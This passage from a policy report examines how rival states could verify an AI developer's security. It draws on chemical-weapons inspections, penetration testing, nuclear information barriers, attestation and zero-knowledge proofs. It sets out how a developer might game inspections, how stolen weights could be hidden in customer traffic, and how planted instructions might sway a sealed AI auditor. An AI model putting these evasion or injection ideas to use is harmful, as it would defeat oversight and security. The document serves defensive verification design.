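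The table gives the latest time for each later step at a site that the host has not declared to the OPCW.

| Hours after the inspectors land | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The host learns which site they want to inspect |
| 12 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the boundary that the accusing state drew, or proposes a wider one |
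| 36 | The host brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 | The inspectors get inside |
| 192 | They finish, unless the host agrees to more time |

The last figure applies if the host delays as long as it can and the inspectors then use all 84 hours of inspection, which run day and night.

Much of the delay is to give the two sides time to argue about the boundary. If they still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's version stands, but the inspectors must also get access to everything inside the original boundary. A host might want a wider boundary to keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings, or to give them more places to search. Experts discussed both tactics at a workshop in Washington (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). An AI developer could similarly include thousands of irrelevant machines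 in the network to be inspected.

A host could remove a lot of evidence in five days. At first, the host monitors its own exits. According to Tucker's account, the OPCW considered this arrangement "utterly lacking in credibility". Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they can search departing trucks and test air and soil just outside it, but they can't search people or private cars. During a trial at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift, and the inspectors concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums.

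Asada cites experts who thought the delay tolerable because the traces of chemical weapons production are very hard to remove. Modern detectors can find them in equipment even after thorough cleaning. A badly configured server leaves no such trace once someone has fixed it, and an undeclared copy of a model's weights could leave in someone's pocket, in one of the cars that inspectors can't search. The nearest equivalent to chemical traces would be the developer's logs, which its own staff may be able to edit. An AI agreement should therefore require developers to keep copies of their logs that nobody can alter, starting well before the first visit.

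### What the host can cover

Once the inspectors are inside, they negotiate with the host over access to particular places. The host may clear sensitive papers out of offices, cover displays, stores and equipment, log off computers, and turn off instruments that show data. It can limit chemical tests to whether a sample contains a banned chemical or one of its breakdown products. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a set number of buildings or rooms instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it can let only individual inspectors into part of the site.

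The host must still allow "the greatest degree of access" it can. Where it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting someone look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and they must not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation. They can't keep information they later find to be irrelevant, though they may still remember it.

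Hosts can also take their constitutions into account. Tucker notes that the American government needs a warrant if the owner of a private site refuses entry. Japan relies on fining people who refuse, according to Thakur and Haru's book. Since American AI developers are private companies, Washington would need their consent or a suitable law before promising Beijing anything. Otherwise a company's lawyers could delay an inspection that the government had already accepted, and China would have trouble telling whether the government had arranged the delay.

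### A right that no state has used

No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). None seems to have done so since. In 1992, some people expected at least three or four requests a year.

Countries have often suspected each other of keeping chemical weapons. In 2003, for example, the United States said publicly that it believed Iran had stockpiled them. Iran denied this, and the United States didn't ask for an inspection. Asada offers several explanations in Thakur and Haru's book. If inspectors found nothing, the public might take that as proof of innocence. The accuser would also have to reveal some of what its spies knew, and the accused could demand an inspection in return. Such a demand would be particularly awkward for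 the United States, because a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow.

States have preferred milder methods than challenge inspections. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used the convention's clarification procedure to question Russia. Russia replied eight days later, and France wrote again in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The OPCW has also sent special missions to Syria and several other countries without any state invoking the challenge procedure.

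The United States and China would probably be as reluctant to accuse each other as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been. Regular visits would suit an AI agreement better because they would imply no accusation, and neither government would have to explain what had made it suspicious. A right to demand challenge inspections could still be useful in reserve, but the convention's record gives little reason to rely on them.

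### Some access to every building

Nobody has carried out a real challenge inspection, so the evidence on how managed access would work in one comes from exercises. Britain held a series of them at government sites, largely to learn how to protect secrets. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the 2002 workshop that no building was too sensitive for "some form of access" if the host prepared the site carefully. He advised hosts to be open wherever they had no specific security concern, because this made inspectors more willing to believe them elsewhere. But hosts who seemed too helpful made inspectors suspect they were being led.

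Walker's conclusion that hosts can tolerate some form of access should make it harder for an AI developer to declare a whole building off limits. But a glance through a doorway counts as access, and an inspector might learn very little from it.

Tucker's summary of the workshop is less favorable to managed access, which it says offers inspectors "few if any benefits" and makes them suspicious when the host covers too much. It describes how a team might wait at the door of an experimental plant while one member walks through to check for weapons. In the workshop's invented scenario, the host of a secret research laboratory offered access to five of its 15 rooms, chosen at random. If only one room had contained something incriminating, the inspectors would have missed it two times out of three. Several experts thought the team should first have walked past all 15 rooms with the doors open,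 and then chosen five.

They also disliked software that hides part of a chemical test's result. At the strictest setting, it gives only a yes or no, so the chemist can't tell which chemical it has found or whether the machine is working properly. It also misses any poison that isn't on the convention's lists. Tucker's summary recommends running the full test while the host watches, which reassures the host that the inspectors aren't looking for anything else but lets the inspectors see the result.

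In one British exercise, the person playing the accusing state's observer also played a spy with a list of secrets to collect, so the hosts confined him to a small room for the whole inspection. He called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. The hosts had protected their secrets, but a real host would also have had to persuade the public that it wasn't hiding a weapon.

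### What chemical companies feared

American chemical companies worried that inspectors would steal trade secrets for foreign competitors. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, explained that a skilled visitor might need only a glimpse of a container label, which could identify a supplier, or of an instrument panel, which could show the exact temperature and pressure of a secret process.

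A trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested whether an inspector could learn trade secrets. One of Monsanto's own chemical engineers, who didn't know the plant, joined the team and acted as a spy. In two and a half days of looking around and reading records, he worked out enough about the process to save a competitor significant time and money. However, he had no inspection duties to distract him, and the hosts watched him less closely than the rest of the team.

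The study nevertheless concluded that inspections might increase the threat of espionage only marginally, because a foreign company would find it easier to bribe an employee than to get a spy onto the team that visited the right plant. In a 1992 survey, chemical companies said that current or former employees had taken part in 37% of the incidents they reported, though only 11 such companies answered. The study also concluded that companies could manage the threat with preparation. This could be inexpensive. For example, a company might be able to put tape over a gauge instead of building a cover for it.

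This reasoning only partly applies to AI. A rival can bribe an AI developer's employees too, so an inspection is never its only way in. But the study considered international teams, which a spy would need some luck to join. If China sent its own officials to an American developer, its intelligence service could choose one of them. The study's case for tape and covers also depended on inspectors being able to see that a process isn't making chemical weapons without knowing its details. Inspectors do need many of the details to judge an AI developer's security.

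### Covering things at an AI developer

Larkfield, the fictional laboratory whose secrets appear in an earlier table, could use most of the convention's measures to protect its research. It could lock away papers on training methods, wipe the whiteboards and cover the researchers' screens. An inspector could still judge how well the laboratory guards its weights.

The same measures cause trouble when Larkfield applies them to its defences. A network map is a sensitive paper, but it is also the evidence that the weights are isolated from the internet. If Larkfield covers the screens in the room where staff monitor alarms, an inspector can't tell whether the staff are watching for intruders. Larkfield can log off its research computers, but the machines that serve customers have to keep running, and an inspector can learn little from a security system that nobody has logged into. Larkfield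 could instead have an employee log in with an account that opens only the page the inspector has asked about.

Admitting only one inspector to the server room would reduce the number of foreigners who see it, but the other inspectors would have to rely on that person's judgement. If they all worked for the same government, the host would also gain little, because one attentive inspector could describe the room to the rest. Letting the host ask for a particular kind of specialist would help more. A lock expert could check the cages around the servers and would probably learn less from the cabling than a network engineer would.

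A deeper problem is how to word the rule on what developers may hide. The convention protects only information unrelated to the inspection, which lets a pesticide plant hide almost everything about its pesticides. The same rule would leave Larkfield's alarm thresholds and unrepaired flaws unprotected. If an AI agreement instead let developers hide anything that might help a thief, Larkfield could hide nearly everything the inspectors had come to see.

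Neither general rule works, so the two governments would have to agree beforehand how much of each piece of evidence the inspectors need. They could also have the inspectors examine only a sample.

### How much a random sample can find

Suppose Larkfield keeps copies of its weights on 20 machines and has secured two of them badly. If inspectors check five machines at random, the chance that they find at least one of the two is

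$$1-\frac{\binom{18}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}}\approx0.45$$

The fraction is the share of all possible samples of five that contain neither faulty machine. If the inspectors check ten machines, the chance of finding a fault rises to about 76%. They would have to check 16 of the 20 to have a more than 95% chance, and that would leave very little hidden. If only one machine were faulty, they would find it 25% of the time by checking five and half the time by checking ten.

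A 45% chance of discovery might be enough to make Larkfield maintain its machines, if the penalty were serious. Repeated visits would also help. If inspectors drew a new sample of five on each of four visits, and Larkfield repaired nothing, they would have a 91% chance of finding at least one of the two faulty machines. But by then they would have seen, on average, about 14 of the 20 machines. Sampling limits what a rival learns in one visit much better than what it learns over several years.

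Tucker's summary recommends random selection for places that look alike from the outside and have the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. This may work less well for servers, even though they seem to fit that description, because companies often set up many machines from a single template. If Larkfield does this and the template contains a mistake, an inspector who checks any one machine will learn of the same weakness on all 20, including the 15 that Larkfield kept out of sight.

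Who picks the sample also matters. Although the convention calls its method "random selective access", it lets the inspectors choose. An honest inspector can then follow up on anything odd, but a spy can ask for the machine that would be most useful in a theft. Drawing lots prevents both. A reasonable compromise would be to draw four machines by lot and let the inspectors choose a fifth.

The two sides don't have to trust each other to make the draw. Each writes a number from 1 to 20 and seals it in an envelope. They open the envelopes together, add the numbers and subtract 20 if the total is more than 20. As long as one side picks its number at random and keeps it secret, the other can't influence the result. If the draw gives a machine they have already selected, they draw again.

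### A plan for inspecting Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's government has made five promises about the laboratory's security, and four inspectors from the rival state have three days to check them. Both governments sign the plan below before the visit.

| Promise | What inspectors examine | What Larkfield may cover | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machines that hold the weights are locked away and isolated from the internet | Four of the 20 machines drawn by lot, and one that the inspectors choose | Manufacturers' labels and all other equipment in the room | Serial numbers, locks, and where each network connection leads |
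| Two people approve every copy of the weights | Ten of the last 20 requests, drawn by lot | Names, which Larkfield replaces with numbers, and research details | The stated reason, and when each person received and approved the request |
| Outgoing data stays below an agreed limit | An attempt by staff to send a dummy file at that limit | The actual limit, which may be lower, and the alarm threshold | Whether the system stops the transfer |
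| Staff repair serious flaws within 14 days | A list of all serious flaws from the past year | Descriptions of the flaws and the machines affected | The dates when staff found and repaired each one |
| Someone responds to alarms at night | A test alarm, which one inspector watches at an hour drawn by lot | Screens and the staff rota | How many people are on duty and what they do |

The last column lists what a rival would learn even if Larkfield carried out the plan perfectly. Some of it is fairly harmless, such as the dates of old repairs, but the copy requests are more dangerous because a thief could learn from them what a convincing request looks like. After the visit, Larkfield could change the request form, brief its approvers, and change the number of people on duty at night. Rebuilding the network's connections would take much longer, so the first row deserves the most debate before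 anyone signs.

The covers also limit what the inspectors can verify. Since they can't read the descriptions of flaws, they can't tell whether Larkfield has left a serious one off the list by calling it minor. Domestic auditors could read the full descriptions and confirm the ratings, but this would help only if the rival was willing to believe them. Nothing in the plan would reveal a 21st machine with an undeclared copy of the weights, except perhaps a copy request that mentions the unlisted machine, and the inspectors would see that request only if Larkfield had recorded it honestly and it turned up in the sample.

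The inspectors' detailed notes could stay in a sealed safe at Larkfield, like those of an international inspectorate. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that during another American trial inspection, the host company installed a locked container for sensitive drawings that inspectors would need again. The inspectors would take home an answer for each promise and a description of what Larkfield had covered.

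Disputes will arise over things the plan didn't foresee. For example, an inspector might find an unlabelled cable running out of a cage, and Larkfield might say it belongs to a confidential project. Under a rule like the convention's, Larkfield could keep the project secret but would have to offer another way of showing that the cable can't carry the weights out. It might unplug the cable while the inspectors watched and show that the machine still worked, but this would prove only that the machine didn't need the cable. Tracing the cable to its other end would be more convincing, and Larkfield could cover the equipment along the route.

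If Larkfield offers nothing that satisfies the inspectors, they should record the question as unsettled, along with what they asked for and what Larkfield refused. The convention's inspectors also have to report how much access and cooperation they received. One unsettled question is weak evidence of cheating, as Washington should have concluded about Iraq's palaces. But a developer could hide a real weakness by refusing the same request at every visit, so the plan should state how many times a question can remain unsettled before the inspecting state may treat it as a broken promise.

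## Letting a rival test the defences by attacking them

The plan for Larkfield would let inspectors confirm that locks, approvals and alarms exist, and that a few of them work when staff try them out. It wouldn't show whether a skilled intruder could get past them. The direct way to find out is a penetration test, but running one would also give a rival practice at breaking into the developer's network without permission.

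### What a test can prove

Interviewing staff, like reading policy documents, won't reveal mistakes that nobody has noticed, because staff can only describe what they think happens. Test attacks can reveal such mistakes, as they have in British finance, where hired testers have attacked the live systems of major firms since 2014 under a Bank of England programme called CBEST. The Bank's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 of these tests, in which testers used 469 tactics successfully. Some staff had kept passwords in spreadsheets and some helpdesks had barely checked who was calling, though the firms almost certainly had written rules against both.

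The same firms rated their own handling of intelligence about attackers above target. Those ratings may have been fair, since handling intelligence is a narrower subject than keeping attackers out, but a regulator who read only them would have had a much more favourable view of the firms' security.

A successful break-in proves that the defences can fail. An unsuccessful attempt is weaker evidence, because the testers may have run out of time or missed the one route that mattered. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has a weakness a top intelligence service could exploit. If the testers would find such a weakness 60% of the time, and they find nothing, the chance that it exists falls to

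$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5}\approx0.29$$

If they would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 47%, and the test was hardly worth running. These numbers are invented, but real tests have the same problem. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that no commercial service can fully imitate the best-resourced states. They add that organisations often give testers too few resources or forbid the methods a real attacker would use, and are then falsely reassured by the result. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells such tests, so their enthusiasm for more testing deserves some caution. Their admission that no company can match the best state hackers is easier to believe, since it doesn't help Irregular's sales.

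Testers can partly make up for their limits by starting with inside access. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving them employees' log-ins, access to the buildings and full knowledge of the system, to simulate what a powerful state could obtain by itself. The test then shows whether an attacker who was already inside could steal the weights, as the UK institute's test did by accident when its models started with a foothold. A developer might give this help to a company it hired, but giving it to a rival's intelligence service would be reckless.

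### Practising for a theft

If a rival's own testers carried out the attack, they would learn which routes into the network work. The developer could close the routes they reported, but it would have to find any others in its logs, which might be incomplete or too long for its staff to read in full.

The testers would also learn how quickly the defenders react. If the test showed that the night staff needed three hours to cut a suspicious connection, the rival would know it had time to copy even a very large model over a fast link. The developer could train its staff to respond faster, but the rival would still know their original response time and could guess how much they had improved.

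A test also gives the rival an excuse for being on the network. Defenders usually aren't told about a test, so when they spot an intruder, the few managers who know about the test have to decide whether to call off the response. A second team from the same country could break in during the weeks of testing and be mistaken for the testers. To tell the two teams apart, the managers would need to check every alarm against a live record of the testers' activity, which the testers might falsify.

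Some of the testers' software may also stay behind. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which sets rules for testing financial firms, requires testers to help clean up afterwards and warns that restoring a system from a backup could bring their tools back. A bank can probably trust a company it hired to remove everything, but a developer that had let in a rival would have to rebuild every machine the testers might have touched.

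### How regulators test banks

CBEST avoids most of these dangers because the bank, the testers and the regulator all want the bank to be hard to attack. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulator asks for a test, and the bank appoints a small control group of senior staff who keep it secret from everyone else. The bank hires two independent, accredited companies. One studies who might attack the bank and how, and the other carries out the attack.

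The attack lasts about 14 weeks and the whole process 9 to 12 months. The control group can halt the test at any time, or help the testers on to the next stage if they get stuck. Before the regulator sees the report, the bank removes staff names, network addresses and details of how it has set up its systems. The regulator still learns how far the testers got and what went wrong, but the test has no pass or fail result. The bank then writes a repair plan, and the Bank of England expects regulators to follow the repairs for 6 to 12 months, or longer if necessary.

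The EU's system is similar. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), a legal news site, EU law requires financial firms chosen for this kind of testing to undergo it at least every three years. Under the ECB framework, the testers attack for at least 12 weeks and then have four weeks to write a report. The defenders learn that the attack was a test only after it ends, and they write their own account within ten weeks. The two teams then review the attack step by step.

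The bank gives the supervising authority a summary and a repair plan, leaving out machine names and similar details if the authority asks. The authority then signs an attestation, which supervisors in other EU countries can rely on instead of repeating the test. The attestation records the dates, what the testers were supposed to attack and whether they met the required standard, but does not list any weaknesses.

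Even in this friendly setting, regulators expect some cheating. The Bank of England asks testers to report any bank that leaves vulnerable systems out of the test, warns its defenders about the test, alters the report or presses for a good result. In the EU, the authority can refuse to sign the attestation if it suspects cheating. A state trying to preserve an AI agreement might be more tempted to cheat than a bank worried about its supervisor's reaction, and the state's own regulators might help it cheat.

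### Designs for testing between rivals

Rivals could change who attacks, what they attack or when anyone hears the result. The table compares five possible designs.

| Design | What the rival learns | How the inspected state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral company attacks the live network | The agreed report, plus anything its spies get from the company | Warn the defenders or leave out the weakest systems |
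| The rival attacks a replica of the network | How the real network works, as far as the replica resembles it | Defend the replica better than the original |
| The rival tries to steal dummy weights from the live network | Working routes to the real weights | Guard the dummy more closely than the real weights |
| Domestic testers attack while the rival watches | Whether they succeed, and whatever the observers see | Choose weak testers or tell them to go easy |
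| Neutral or domestic testers attack, and the rival gets the findings only after repair | Past mistakes and how fast the developer fixes them | Alter the findings or never declare the repairs finished |

A neutral company's files would attract spies from every country, just as a neutral inspectorate's would. The company would also be no better than other commercial testers at imitating a powerful state unless the developer gave it a lot of help.

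Testing on a replica would keep the rival off the real network, but CBEST requires live systems unless law or ethics prevents it, and the reasons apply to AI developers too. A replica lacks customers, tired night-shift staff and the forgotten machines that the developer doesn't know it owns. Someone would also have to compare the replica with the original to check that the developer hadn't made the replica more secure. The rival would see the real settings if it made the comparison itself, and would have to trust domestic auditors if they made it instead. A convincing replica would also give the rival a practice copy that it would otherwise have to build from its inspectors' notes. The developer should at least keep the replica on its own premises and dismantle it afterwards. Replicas make more sense for testing sabotage, where a successful attack on the live network could do serious damage.

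Testers can try to steal dummy weights instead of the real ones. The developer creates a file of random numbers the same size as its model and encrypts it, so that it looks like the encrypted weights. Testers who extract the file have stolen nothing of value, but their route probably leads to the real weights as well. The method therefore protects the model from a rival's testers only during the test, and suits domestic testers much better. To prevent the developer from giving the dummy special protection, the two sides could choose by lot which of the machines that hold weights will store it, and tell as few of the defenders as possible. An observant administrator might still notice that no customer uses that copy.

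Using domestic testers keeps knowledge of the attack routes inside the country, but an observer can't easily tell whether a team is failing or pretending to fail. The rival could choose the testing company from an approved list, and the contract could pay a large bonus for getting the dummy out. Observers could also have fake passwords hidden around the network. A team that found none of them in three months would be either incompetent or dishonest.

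The most capable domestic testers may be unavailable for this. Gekker and colleagues recommend government-led tests because agencies can use intelligence about how real attackers behave. But an intelligence agency is unlikely to let a rival watch it work, and the rival would have little reason to believe the agency's own account.

### Keeping the findings until the repairs are done

A dispute over Microsoft's software shows why the timing of disclosure matters. Microsoft gives some security companies early details of flaws in its products so that they can protect their customers. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, Microsoft told participating companies, including Chinese ones, about a flaw in its SharePoint software three times between 24 June and 7 July 2025. Attacks that Microsoft blamed on Chinese state hackers began on 7 July. Claims Journal (2025) reported that they breached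 more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons.

The dates are suspicious, but nobody has shown that a member leaked the flaw, and Microsoft said it had "multiple working theories". Microsoft still changed its rules so that members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government now get only a general description, at the same time as the repair. China has such a law, which gives companies and researchers 48 hours to report any flaw they find. Testers subject to that law couldn't promise to keep an American developer's flaws secret unless Beijing exempted them. A Chinese developer would have a similar worry, because American agencies keep some software flaws secret to use in spying.

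An AI agreement could similarly delay the release of findings until the developer had made its repairs. This works only if the testers aren't the rival's own people, who would remember what they found. Gekker and colleagues give example deadlines of two weeks for urgent flaws and four for other serious ones, followed by a retest. The experience with British banks suggests that some repairs will take much longer, so the agreement should set a maximum delay. The testers could seal a copy of their report on the last day of the test so that the developer can't rewrite it before release.

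Even a bare yes or no can help a rival that wants to steal the real weights. If the rival hears that the dummy weights got out, it knows that a route exists and that it may have only weeks to find it. Both states should therefore release every result, good or bad, at a fixed time after the test, say six months. If they delayed only the bad results, the rival would soon realise what a delay meant.

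Old findings can still help a rival. The Bank of England warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place. If a developer removed one exposed password but didn't change the habits that exposed it, a rival reading about it six months later would know to look for others. The retest should cover the cause as well as the flaw itself.

### What the testers reveal about themselves

A state that attacks its rival's network also risks revealing its own methods. European tests are designed to teach the defenders as much as possible, so the testers log everything they do, the defenders collect evidence of the attack, and the two teams discuss every step. An intelligence service that followed this procedure would show its rival in detail how it attacks networks.

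The defenders might even reuse the attackers' tools. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group that researchers link to China, had used versions of American intelligence tools at least a year before someone leaked them online. Symantec thought Buckeye might have reconstructed them from traffic it had recorded during an American attack, but couldn't prove it. A supervised test would make such recording much easier, because the defenders would know when to expect the attack.

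A sensible intelligence service would therefore hold back its best tools, along with any AI model it wouldn't want to run on the host's machines. If it then failed to break in, its government would know that the test had been half-hearted and would learn little about whether the developer could stop a serious attack. The host might not know this and could become overconfident in its defences. A state with much better hackers than its rival would have the most to lose by revealing what they can do. Both sides can avoid the problem by using domestic testers with ordinary commercial tools and letting them start inside the network.

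### A test that both sides might accept

The most promising design combines several of these ideas. The rival chooses a company from a list of domestic testers, and a random draw decides which live machine will hold the dummy weights. The testers start with an ordinary employee's access and have at least 12 weeks to get the weights out. The developer repairs whatever weaknesses they find, and then a different company makes a second attempt. On the fixed date, the rival learns the results of both attempts, the type of each weakness and how long the repair took, but no machine names or network addresses.

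The rival would still have to worry that the testers hadn't tried hard, or that the developer had secretly made their task harder. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes exercises to discover how states might evade a check. The two governments could run one on a fictional laboratory before the first real test. Each would ask a team to get a good test result for a badly defended laboratory without breaking the written rules. If either team succeeded, the governments would know which rule to rewrite.

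## Answering the inspector's question without showing the defences

A rival could learn from the test described above whether the dummy weights got out, without learning how, but only if it believed the testers. A possible substitute for that trust comes from nuclear arms control. An information barrier is a device or procedure that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. If engineers could build one for AI security, inspectors would learn only whether a developer's defences met the agreed standard.

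### A box that neither side trusts

New START's covers let inspectors count warheads, but a count can't show whether an object that a country hands over for dismantling is a real warhead. Radiation measurements can, though they may also reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier takes the measurement and discards the revealing parts.

If the host builds the box, the inspectors can't rule out a hidden circuit that passes every fake. If the inspectors' government builds it, the host can't rule out a hidden memory that stores the design. Opening the box doesn't rule out either one, because a modern chip can contain millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to show.

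*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore et al., 2026) describes a device with no software or programmable parts, built from about 500 common electronic components. Each component is large enough to X-ray, test or cut open, and signals that might reveal a secret pass through only 15 of them.

The inspectors first need a genuine warhead for comparison, which they might take from a randomly chosen deployed missile. The device sends pulses of neutrons through it. Slower neutrons arrive later, so arrival time shows a neutron's energy, and uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies. The device counts the neutrons that arrive 54 to 58 millionths of a second after each pulse, a range in which uranium-235 absorbs many, and those that arrive 95 to 105 millionths after it, a range in which it doesn't. It discards everything else and shows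 each count on a row of lights. The inspectors divide the first count rate by the second, do the same for the object they are checking, and compare the two ratios. The host also puts a sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness in the beam both times, so the inspectors can't use the ratio to work out the warhead's contents.

In the trial, highly enriched uranium stood in for the real warhead and gave a ratio of 0.372, while depleted uranium stood in for the fake and gave 0.482. The difference was six times the statistical uncertainty. But these were simple plates, and the team didn't test a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The detector, cables and power supply could also contain something hidden, and Kowitt and colleagues leave checking them to future work. They add that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms control agreement.

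The warhead inspectors also have a genuine warhead to compare with, but nobody can provide an example of a secure AI laboratory. So the two governments would have to write a list of machine-checkable claims that define "secure".

### Attestation by hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. Attestation shows an outsider which program is running there.

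The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key for signing messages. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash together, so nobody can reuse an old reply. The inspector then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with the approved program's.

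Larkfield, the fictional laboratory, could use attestation to show that the machines holding its weights run software that won't release the weights without two approvals. The inspector wouldn't need to see the weights or the approvers' names. But attestation only identifies the software. The chip will confirm that Larkfield is running the approved program even if that program has a flaw.

The inspector also has to trust the manufacturer. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an American group that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Anyone who extracts a chip's key can forge its replies, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier work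 on verification warns that current chips aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

### Zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben puts them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, so the chance of her being right 20 times in a row would be

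$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20}\approx0.000001$$

After 20 correct answers Ben can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still has no idea which ball is red.

Computers can do something similar with records. Larkfield would hash its approval log together with a secret random number and give the inspectors the hash. This commits Larkfield to that version of the log without revealing it. Larkfield's computer would then produce a mathematical proof that the hashed log contains two different authorised signatures for every copy of the weights. The inspectors could check the proof on their own computer without learning any names or dates.

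Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, applies this method to a country's warhead records. Each time a warhead moves, the owner adds an entry and proves that the move obeys the treaty, without disclosing the location. The system combines American and Russian hash standards and stays secure as long as one of them is secure, so neither country has to trust the other's standard. The United States and China could do the same by combining an American standard with SM3, the Chinese one.

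A proof about a log doesn't show that the log is accurate. Perry argues that both nuclear powers have strong reasons to keep accurate records, because losing track of a warhead is dangerous. Larkfield has weaker reasons to record every copy of its weights, and a disloyal administrator who secretly copied them wouldn't record it. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, explains that private computation could make a rival certain that the correct code had run on the correct data, but with security records, most of the difficulty is in establishing that the data are correct.

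Computation is less of an obstacle to zero-knowledge proofs about logs than to those about models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for language models with tens of billions of parameters, but checking signatures on a few thousand requests takes far less computation than running such a model.

### A sealed room with two sets of computers

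Cankaya's own design doesn't require the two governments to trust the same chip. Devices on a data centre's cables would compute hashes of its traffic. The inspecting state would receive the hashes, and the developer would keep the traffic. Later, the inspecting state would pick some hashes at random, and the developer would load the matching records into computers with no outside connection. A program that both governments had approved would check the records and release an answer in an agreed format.

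Each side would rely on computers it had supplied, and the two sets would check each other's results. If the results disagreed, investigators would have to find out whether someone had cheated or a machine had failed. Confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

Cankaya wants to find out which AI models a data centre runs and why, but a similar room could check Larkfield's security. Larkfield would load its network map and settings, and a program would look for any route to the internet from the machines that hold the weights. The inspectors would learn only whether it had found one.

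Answering some questions takes judgement as well as calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an employer who needs a conclusion based on confidential medical records. Someone qualified has to assess the records before there is a conclusion to prove. Someone would likewise have to judge whether Larkfield's plan for responding to a theft was any good.

An AI might make that judgement. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes placing an AI auditor inside sealed hardware, where it could examine private documents or code and give signed answers without releasing the material. The two governments would have to agree on an AI they both trusted. Larkfield might also hide instructions in its documents to sway the auditor. The grant-evaluation paper raises the same concern about applicants whose proposals an AI will read.

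### Which claims suit these methods?

The table lists claims about a developer's security, roughly from the easiest to confirm to the hardest. The order is a judgement.

| Claim | What these methods could confirm | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaves the weights' machines only through one slow link | A meter shows that traffic stayed under the limit | A second cable, or a drive in someone's pocket |
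| Only approved software can read the weights | Attestation identifies the software | Flaws in the software or the chip |
| No route connects the weights to the internet | A sealed check finds no route on the network map | Equipment missing from the map |
| Two people approve every copy | A zero-knowledge proof confirms two signatures on every logged request | Unlogged copies, and approvers who don't read the requests |
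| Staff repair serious flaws within 14 days | A proof compares the recorded dates | Flaws that staff never found or wrongly called minor |
| Staff with access are loyal | A proof shows that each has a valid vetting certificate | A vetted employee who is working for a spy service |
| No intruder is in the network | A sealed search finds no known signs of one | An intruder who leaves no known signs |

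The slow link most resembles the warhead device, because the question is about a quantity and the equipment can be simple. An old-fashioned serial connection running at 115,200 bits per second would need more than two years to send out a terabyte of weights, and engineers from both countries could test its speed with ordinary instruments. Such a link would suit a model that a developer had promised to lock away, although inspectors would still have to look for other cables and check what people carried out.

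A model that serves customers needs a faster link. Suppose Larkfield sends its customers four megabytes of text per second. A thief who replaced all of that text with pieces of the weights could remove a terabyte in about three days. Traffic would not exceed its normal level, so a meter alone would not detect the theft.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to check what the traffic contains. The inspecting state would hash and timestamp everything that entered or left the data centre, and the developer would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. If a sealed room reran a random sample of customers' requests, a piece of the weights posing as an answer should stand out. Suppose the thief were more patient and replaced only 1% of the answers. The theft would then take more than nine months, and the chance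 of catching at least one false answer in a sample of 500 would be

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx0.99$$

The thief might do better by hiding a little data in each of many genuine answers. The same model can answer the same request slightly differently on different runs, so the check would need to control that variation or tolerate some of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, outlines ways to control it.

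No similar refinement would prove that employees are loyal or that no intruder is present. A certificate records what a vetting officer concluded in the past, and a sealed search can look only for signs its designers thought to include. Inspectors should therefore ask for narrower promises, such as a limit on what one disloyal employee could copy alone.

### What is ready

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check rules on AI models, data and code. Three use hardware: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence. These could start with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the hardware until researchers make substantial progress.

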